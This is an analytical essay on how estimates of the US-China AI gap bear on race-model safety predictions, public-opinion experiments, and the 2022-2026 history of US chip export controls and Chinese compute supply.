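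Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that when small leads are decisive and enmity is high, knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. When luck matters more, knowing both is safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory and so even close rivals take more care. This reversal happens at *m* = 6 in the case the researchers plot. They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, which can halve the precautions both take.

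In both models, a tie is the worst case if the two sides know their relative positions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed* because their model lets countries wait before using a technology. The technology becomes safer as its developers learn more about it, so the danger is that someone will use it too early. A follower waits until it has caught up if it does not greatly mind losing or has little chance of winning, but one that badly wants to avoid losing, and is capable enough to have a real chance, risks using a version it does not fully understand. If such a follower catches up, the risk to both sides falls, so keeping a hostile and capable rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it draw level.

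Katzke and Futerman worry that a race could also lead to war. They assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country, even one with nuclear weapons. A country that saw itself losing might then attack the leader's data centres before the leader finished building it. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side had time for safety. Katzke and Futerman don't defend the assumption, but show that it makes racing dangerous.

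| Model | When a narrow gap is more dangerous | When a wider gap is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Both sides know the gap | Not predicted |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both sides know the gap | Not predicted |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Enmity is moderate or the follower is weak | Enmity is high and the follower is capable |
| Katzke and Futerman | The main danger is losing control of AI | The main danger is an attack on the leader |

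A gap also affects whether rivals can agree to avoid a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap lies within certain limits.

In two models from 2026, rivals can watch each other and respond. In the first, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. If the companies start level, both do better by slowing down when racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. But over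 a range of moderate risks, racing and slowing down are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

When the companies in this model slow down, the leader pauses once its capabilities are far enough ahead of safety research, while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. A follower's rapid progress is therefore not evidence that restraint at the frontier has failed. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

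Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also models distrust between companies. If each company thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, neither stops, and disaster is certain in the end. Seeing a rival stop quickly enough can prevent this. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once and cannot respond to what they see, which helps explain why information helps less in that model.

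### Adding a mistaken estimate

None of these calculations includes a false estimate of the gap, but one is easy to add. In the version of the race without luck, with maximum enmity and full precautions that last ten months, a leader that knows it is six months ahead spends six months on precautions, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If a forecast convinces it that its lead is only two months, it spends two months on precautions, and the risk doubles to 80 percent. A rival that knows the true gap does not respond, because it could not win even by skipping every precaution.

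The rival has a reason to react when luck affects who wins. Suppose that finishing a month earlier gives only a 73 percent chance of winning (*m* = 10 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula), and that the rival knows the true gap and sees how much the leader is rushing.

| | Leader knows it is six months ahead | Leader thinks it is two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's precautions | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
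| Rival's precautions | 1.2 months | 1.0 month |
| Rival's chance of winning | 18% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster | 51% | 71% |

The rival cuts its precautions slightly, but its chance of winning still falls sharply. The forecast that the rival was about to catch up has made it less likely to win and made the race more dangerous for everyone.

The leader can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its lead. In the version without luck, suppose the leader is two months ahead but thinks it is six months ahead. It spends six months on precautions, and the rival can win by spending just under four months on them. The leader loses, but the risk of disaster is about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent if the leader had known its true lead. A government that cares mainly about winning would therefore rather overestimate its rival than underestimate it, even though overestimating makes a disaster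 more likely.

In these calculations the rival's capability is fixed, so a forecast cannot make the rival stronger. In the trust dilemma, though, a forecast can make the rival race, much as the expectation of war leads to war between the two nations in Merton's example. Suppose both countries are holding back, and a false report convinces one that the other has started to race. It races too, because it expects to get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The other country now faces the same choice and also races. The first country then sees its rival racing, as the report had said, and both get 1 instead of the 10 they would have got by holding back.

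The atomic bomb is the usual historical example of such a mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the US tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a rival explains the programme's start better than its continuation, as with the Minuteman missiles.

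Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the missile gap, but their model describes taking fewer precautions, not building more missiles.

### What the models leave out

One counterexample from a model is enough to disprove a general claim, such as the claim that more information always makes a race safer or that a clear lead always reduces the danger. But a government cannot use the models to determine which example its own situation resembles, because nobody has measured enmity between the US and China or how decisive a small lead in AI would be, and the predictions can reverse when assumptions about either change. The percentages above come from invented inputs and are not estimates of how likely a real disaster is.

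Most of these models also have only two players, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when there are more than two teams, the leader chooses its level of safety based on its lead over the second-place team. The leading AI developers in late 2026 are all American, so by this logic they should worry more about each other than about China. The distance to China would matter more only if Chinese developers cared much more about losing than American developers do.

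Models of two rational states also leave out the differing beliefs and bargaining within each country, such as the bargaining in Washington over the number of Minuteman missiles. They assume that people respond to a rival in the way that serves them best, an assumption that experiments can test.

### Experiments and war games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds played Unsafe, up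 to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. The clearest pattern the researchers found in later analysis was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

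The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. In this experiment, the rival's previous move predicted behaviour better than the size of the gap did.

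Participants could also see both players' exact positions, so they could not misjudge the gap. Because Unsafe development paid more in every round, some people would probably have chosen it even without fear of losing.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older survey experiment that tested messages about an AI arms race on the American public. All respondents read that such a race was beginning, and some, chosen at random, also read a short news article. One version said that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third paired the same warning with Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity.

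Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. Talk of a race could still have an effect that this comparison missed, since even the people who read no article had just read that a race was under way.

GovAI also asked each person to rate AI research in either the US or China. Of those asked about China, 52 percent rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the US. GovAI recommended testing how people's opinions would change if they were given accurate information about the two countries' capabilities.

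Later polls measure what Americans want, but not how a new estimate of the gap would change their preferences. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. But in an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

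War games let people respond to a rival over many moves. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, teams play governments or technology companies in a race to advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman cite it as evidence that countries in second place regularly end up fighting. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from the views of the game's three senior facilitators. Without comparison groups that play the same game with a different gap, their experience cannot show whether being behind caused the fighting or the rules made it likely anyway.

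No published experiment appears to have directly tested the effect of a gap estimate. A researcher could randomly assign officials or AI company employees to be told that China is three, seven or 14 months behind, then ask how much safety testing they would require before releasing a model. The researcher could then correct the figure and ask again to see whether any effect was reversed.

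## Gap estimates in the record of US chip export controls

The history of US chip rules is indirect evidence of how officials react to estimates of the gap. Since 2022, the government has tightened or loosened the rules about ten times and has usually explained why, mostly citing military uses of AI, loopholes in earlier rules and American technological leadership in general. Estimates of the gap in months come mainly from people trying to influence the rules.

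The table lists the main decisions. The estimate for 2022 comes from Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, those for April to July 2025 come from David Sacks, and the rest come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated many of its figures after the earlier decisions, so officials did not have them at the time.

| Date | Decision | Direction | Main official reason | Estimated US lead in AI models |
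|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter | Military advantage | 3 years or more |
| Oct 2023 | More chips and more countries covered | Tighter | Loopholes | 7 months (avg.) |
| Dec 2024 | New limits on China's chipmaking | Tighter | Weapons and military AI | 7 months (avg.) |
| Jan 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Tighter | Security of AI built abroad | 7 months (avg.) |
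| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Use in Chinese supercomputers | 3–6 months |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | Looser | Burden on companies and allies | 3–6 months |
| July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser | Chinese reliance on US technology | 3–6 months |
| Jan 2026 | Approval of H200 sales | Looser | Benefit to US technology companies | 6 months (avg.) |
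| Nov 2026 | Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | Tighter | Circumvention | 6–7 months |

After 2022, the government tightened the rules five times and loosened them three times, while these estimates stayed between three and seven months.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

Before 2022, the US aimed to keep Chinese chip technology a certain distance behind its own. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, described this policy as a "sliding scale" that required the US to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips.

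A generation of chips lasts roughly two years, so the old policy implied a lead of about four years. Sullivan did not say how far ahead the US was in 2022, in either chips or AI. He argued from China's intentions, describing a competitor determined to overtake the US and willing to spend almost without limit to do it. He also gave a reason for controls that did not depend on a gap, saying restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could harm an adversary and eventually weaken its forces.

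Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS later described its targets as chips "critical for military advantage". Nobody was yet measuring how many months Chinese chatbots trailed American ones, because ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. Chow reports that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. Officials who believed this could still support the rule, because Sullivan's aim set no point at which the lead would be large enough.

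### Closing loopholes in 2023 and 2024

The October 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS switched to measuring how much calculation a chip can do for its size, which brought the H800 under the ban.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries. BIS had brought Macau under the rules that January because of a similar risk, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Officials did not need to know how good Chinese AI models were to see that Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just under the limit.

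The 2023 rule left another loophole in the controls. It banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced American chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

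In December 2024, BIS issued new rules aimed at China's own chip industry. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the rules would make it harder for China to produce chips for the next generation of weapons and for AI with military uses.

The Biden administration published its last major rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It widened the chip controls and added controls on the trained parameters of some advanced closed models. It placed no limits on 18 allies and partners. Most other countries could import 50,000 advanced chips each, and companies that met American security standards could buy more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. The White House wanted the world's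 AI to run "on American rails". The limits therefore concerned where companies could build large data centres and did not depend on how far China trailed.

Nvidia also cited the American lead, but to argue against the rule. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* quotes Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle warning that the rule would undermine the innovation "that has kept the U.S. ahead". Finkle did not say how far ahead the US was.

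### DeepSeek R1 and the H20

DeepSeek's R1, released a week after the diffusion rule, may have changed US chip policy in 2025 more than any other model. Its release led many people in Washington to think China was closer to the US in AI than they had believed, and it drew attention to the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had used H800s, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia CEO*. The US had banned H800 sales to China by then, but Nvidia was selling another reduced-performance chip there, the H20.

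In March 2025, the Trump administration added Chinese companies working on advanced chips and AI to its trade blacklist, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). In April, it told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, which effectively ended the sales. The timing suggests that R1 made officials more willing to act. But Nvidia told its investors that officials required the licence because they feared Chinese buyers would use the H20 in supercomputers.

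Three months later, the administration said it would license the H20 after all. Sacks, one of several advisers, gave the same estimate of the US lead in June as in January, so his estimate cannot explain why the government first stopped the sales and then allowed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal, saying that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that the US should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

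The withdrawal of the diffusion rule in May 2025 had little to do with Chinese progress either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes it to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The withdrawal eased controls on much of the world, but at the same time BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law. It also told them to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

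### The H200 decision

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's newest chips and has about 29 percent of the B300's processing performance by the government's measure.

The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" but does not estimate how large it is. Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the US, exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS wrote that these conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the US.

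This is a much weaker standard than Sullivan's, since even a tiny lead would meet it. In practice, the decision resembled the old sliding scale, under which the US could sell China older technology and keep the newest for itself.

The public case for the sales was commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, predicted in its announcement (BIS, 2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The government also stood to earn money. It raised tariffs on chips of the same class at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). It also takes 25 percent of the sales, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*.

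Trump boasted of a large lead that same week, and believing in it may have made him more comfortable with the decision. But his administration had also resumed H20 sales when its AI adviser thought the lead was only three to six months.

BIS was stricter with Chinese companies outside China, and the January rule kept the presumption that it would refuse them licences. On 31 May, it issued guidance confirming that sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries required a licence, though the subsidiaries could keep using chips they had already bought. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, took this as a sign that American firms had been making such sales illicitly, and blamed the withdrawal of the diffusion rule for partly suspending the controls. At the time of the withdrawal, Mondaq reported that BIS had announced no change to its older rules on Chinese-owned companies.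 The guidance came 30 days after CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind, but it settled a legal question that was more than a year old.

### Kimi K3 and Congress

Congress was already working on tighter controls before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported early that morning that lawmakers were advancing new export control bills. One proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, so the bill was a response to that decision rather than to a new Chinese model.

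Estimates of the gap did play a part in the lobbying. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and on 15 July its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, told the Aspen Security Forum that the US was six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. Chhabra was the senior director for technology at the National Security Council in the weeks before the October 2022 rule, according to the transcript of Brookings' *Global China* (2022).

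Axios reported that before Kimi K3, American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. This is some of the best evidence that the estimates affected how urgent the problem seemed. It also suggests that some policymakers thought six months was a safe lead, although no lead counted as safe under Sullivan's aim.

Chow wrote that after Kimi K3, the US lead seemed to have shrunk "from months to weeks", and that Washington faced three difficult questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to spread American AI abroad. Chow's questions did not include chip sales to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted to cut China off from American chips, but BIS made no major change to its chip rules for four months. By then, the measured gap had grown from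 4.4 months to between six and seven.

Kimi K3 may also have influenced chip policy because of how it was reportedly trained. According to McGuire's interview with Froman, the White House said that Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot had got around the controls, however far behind the model was. BIS's November rule added Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil to the countries that need a licence to receive advanced chips. But Thailand had been a leading importer of such chips for years, so BIS had reason to worry about it before Kimi K3.

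### The November 2026 rule

The rule on rented computing power followed a scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because it suspected that chips were being diverted. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials inspected the company in June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to it that month, and the Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

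In November 2026, news organisations reported an alleged affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. NPR could not verify the claims, and the attorney general said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy, MeriTalk reported. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November, but he soon returned to the job. Three days after the resignation, BIS announced the new rule, and Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of failures that "help give away America's technology advantage in AI".

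The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called the rule "long-awaited" and noted that it could help the department answer its critics. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over rented computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill. In January, the H200 rule had already required exporters to list any remote users whose parent companies were in China.

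Officials also disagreed about whether to act. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of a split within the government. HeadTopics reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had long wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and that the Commerce Department had ignored him. If that is right, the scandal helped officials who already favoured stricter controls prevail.

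The official reasons for the rule concern gaps in the law. The rule's stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US security, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule's text describes it as a "logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

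BIS says its 2023 rule already covered some of this renting, including from data centres that sell most of their computing power to one Chinese company. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computing power as a service fell outside the export rules. But if BIS sees the November rule mainly as clarifying existing law, it doesn't need a new estimate of the gap to justify the rule.

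The rule is also hard to reconcile with the H200 decision if the size of the gap drove both. A data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies above a threshold equivalent to 758 H100 or H200 chips, according to National Law Review. The January change could have let Chinese companies buy more than a thousand times that many H200s, and a rented H200 is as useful for training a model as an owned one. At the White House on 16 November, Trump was still defending sales of chips below the most advanced level as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

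One can defend both policies at once. Foreign data centres can offer Chinese companies newer chips than the H200, and the government can inspect and tax direct sales more easily than it can trace who is renting. The November threshold also triggers a licence application, which BIS may approve. These reasons for controlling who gets which chips apply whether China is three or nine months behind.

### How one number supports opposite policies

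People on both sides of the debate over chip controls can accept the same estimate of the gap. They can argue from a small gap that the controls have failed or that the US must tighten them, and from a large gap that the controls work or that the US can safely sell more chips. Each conclusion also depends on an assumption about what would happen under a different policy.

| Estimate | Conclusion | Premise it needs | Who argues this way |
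|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | The controls have failed, so relax them | China would be about as close without them | Jensen Huang |
| Small gap | Tighten the controls | China would be even closer without them, and the US can close the loopholes | Chris McGuire |
| Large gap | The controls work, so keep them | The gap would shrink if the US relaxed them | Anthropic, in its forecast for 2028 |
| Large gap | More sales are safe | The sales would use up little of the lead | Donald Trump, by implication |

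In May 2025, Huang called the controls a "failure" because they had given Chinese companies the determination and government support to develop faster. His argument also depends on the help to Chinese chipmakers outweighing the harm to Chinese AI developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also had money at stake, since China had once provided about 26 percent of its revenue, according to Capacity Media.

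In July 2026, McGuire drew the opposite conclusion from a similarly small gap. He argued that Chinese companies were staying six to eight months behind only by using every available route to American technology, and that they were becoming more dependent on it. He therefore expected that cutting them off would widen the gap. He added that a wider lead would give the US time to write sensible safety rules, and that China would cut corners on safety if it thought it could catch up.

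Chhabra's figures for the lead with and without distillation are a better argument than the lead alone, because they include an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. But they support action only against distillation. The case for tighter chip controls needs a separate estimate of how much chips affect the lead.

Anthropic's forecast for 2028 links a large lead to chip controls, but it assumes the size of the effect instead of measuring it. Trump has implied that a large lead makes sales safe by boasting about the lead while approving sales, but he has not made the argument explicitly. That argument depends on at least a rough estimate of how much the sales would shrink the lead.

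These arguments depend on how much the gap would change if China had more chips. Suppose China is seven months behind and a sale would double the compute of its leading labs. At the rate of progress implied by the Institute for Progress's figures, the gap would eventually shrink by about three and a quarter months. Someone who expects Huawei to supply equivalent chips soon even without the sale would predict almost no lasting change. A new benchmark that put the gap at five months instead of seven would give little reason to revise either prediction, so the disagreement about the sale would continue.

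### When no lead is large enough

Sullivan's aim of a lead "as large as possible" further weakens the link between gap estimates and policy. Under a sliding scale with a target lead of, say, 12 months, an estimate of eight months is a reason to tighten controls, and an estimate of 15 months is a reason to leave them alone or relax them. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to tighten controls in both cases if doing so would widen the lead, although the lower estimate makes it more urgent.

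The main reason to stop tightening chip controls is that they lose American companies sales, annoy allies and encourage China to make its own chips. A government that weighs these harms should tighten its rules only while another month of lead is worth more than the harm done to gain it. The size of the present gap then matters if, for example, the tenth month of lead is worth less than the third. But officials would have to say what each month is for, and the people Qian questioned in Washington could not even say how many months would be enough.

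Sullivan's defenders can reply that he sought the largest possible lead only in "foundational" technologies such as advanced chips. In his speech, he named three families of technologies and said that a select few would matter far more than the rest. A lead in chips helps a country in many other fields, including the design of better chips, so a larger lead may always be useful. Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration had tried to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict.

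There are also practical reasons not to return to a target. A sliding scale requires a reliable measure of the lead, and estimates for Kimi K3 alone ranged from six weeks to 11 months. Under a six-month target, the lowest estimate would have justified tightening controls and the highest would have justified relaxing them. Chip factories and data centres also take years to build, so a government that waits for the measured gap to fall below its target may act too late.

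The argument about scope has become less convincing as the controls have spread. In 2022, the US restricted sales of certain chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By the end of 2026, it also required licences for sales to many other countries and to foreign data centres that rent out a few hundred chips. The US also sets no limit on the lead it seeks, which gives Beijing little reason to hold back, since no step short of abandoning advanced AI would make that lead large enough.

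The US has not consistently sought the largest possible lead. It allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025 and approved H200 sales in 2026. Sullivan's doctrine can explain why officials saw no need to estimate the gap before tightening the rules, but money, trade talks and the interests of American companies better explain the decisions to loosen them.

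## What the controls did to the gap and to China's chip programme

After four years of chip controls, Chinese AI companies are short of compute and still depend heavily on American chips. They buy some legally, smuggle others into the country and rent more in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress estimates that renting provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggling about a fifth, according to Hindustan Times. China's own chip industry has also grown quickly in that time. The controls may therefore be holding Chinese AI back now while helping China build a chip industry that eventually makes the controls ineffective.

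### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives IFP's forecast that China's compute will grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and that the rented part will grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. Renting would provide more than two-fifths of the growth. IFP was still urging Washington to restrict renting at the time, so the forecast does not include the effect of the November rule.

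Estimates of China's total compute vary widely, but those of the rented part are close.

| Estimate | Total, in H100 equivalents | Rented |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | Over a third, or about 1 million |
| IFP, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | 1.2 million |

China's supply grew during the year but probably did not double in seven months, so much of the difference must come from the methods. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached its April total by counting chips. The next day, a second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute Chinese companies need for their work and got almost the same number. The second analyst already knew the first result and admitted to a lot of guesswork, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

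Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents went missing or were diverted to smugglers by the end of 2025. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is publicly reported, so Epoch AI assumed a range of 10 to 80 percent. A second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Combined, the two calculations give a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent.

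Trade records provide a separate check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. When Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, 80,000 Hours reports. Few measures have had such a visible effect on the flow of chips, though some smugglers may have moved to other countries.

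Export controls can slow Chinese developers down even when some chips are smuggled in, because they raise the developers' costs. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a company with a fixed budget can buy fewer of them.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

China's own factories are the source of chips that Washington can least easily cut off, but they don't yet produce much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they will provide less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

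The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor at high speed. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use HBM made in China. The leading Chinese producer, CXMT, has started making HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works, according to Hindustan Times.

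Other estimates of Huawei's output are similarly low. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately used generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. The Institute for Progress compared Huawei's output with all American production, and Feith cited the institute's figures in congressional testimony in June 2026.

| Estimate of Huawei's compute output | Compared with | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
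|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, generous assumptions | Nvidia | 5% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Nvidia | – | Under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Nvidia | – | About 0.5% | – | About 1% |
| Institute for Progress | US production | 1–4% | 1–2% | – | – |

Forecasts of self-sufficiency look much better for China. The bank UBS thinks domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Morgan Stanley expects 70 percent by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

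But a self-sufficiency rate measures the domestic share of China's supply, so it rises when foreign supply falls. Suppose China gets 40 units of compute from its own chips and 60 from foreign ones. If it loses 55 of the foreign units, its self-sufficiency rises from 40 to almost 90 percent, while its total supply falls by more than half. Both banks could be right even if Chinese developers don't have enough chips.

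### The first weeks of the November rule

Most evidence about the rule on rented compute is what companies expect, because few have yet lost access to chips they were using. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but according to VOA, some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned about slower training, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent expected little harm to its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models. Its strategy chief said it could run them on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

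Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on a call the next day that the rule would affect next year's products and services, and that compute in China might be scarcest in 2027 and 2028 (HK01, *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*). Alibaba expects its cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent in the next financial year and by more than 50 percent in 2028. It may lower its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity.

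When they gave these warnings, both companies had reason to blame Washington for a slowdown, because Tencent had just missed analysts' revenue forecasts and Alibaba had spent about 34 billion yuan more than it took in that quarter. But Lau and Wu could have said less, and telling investors that the next model will be late also gives them a reason to sell.

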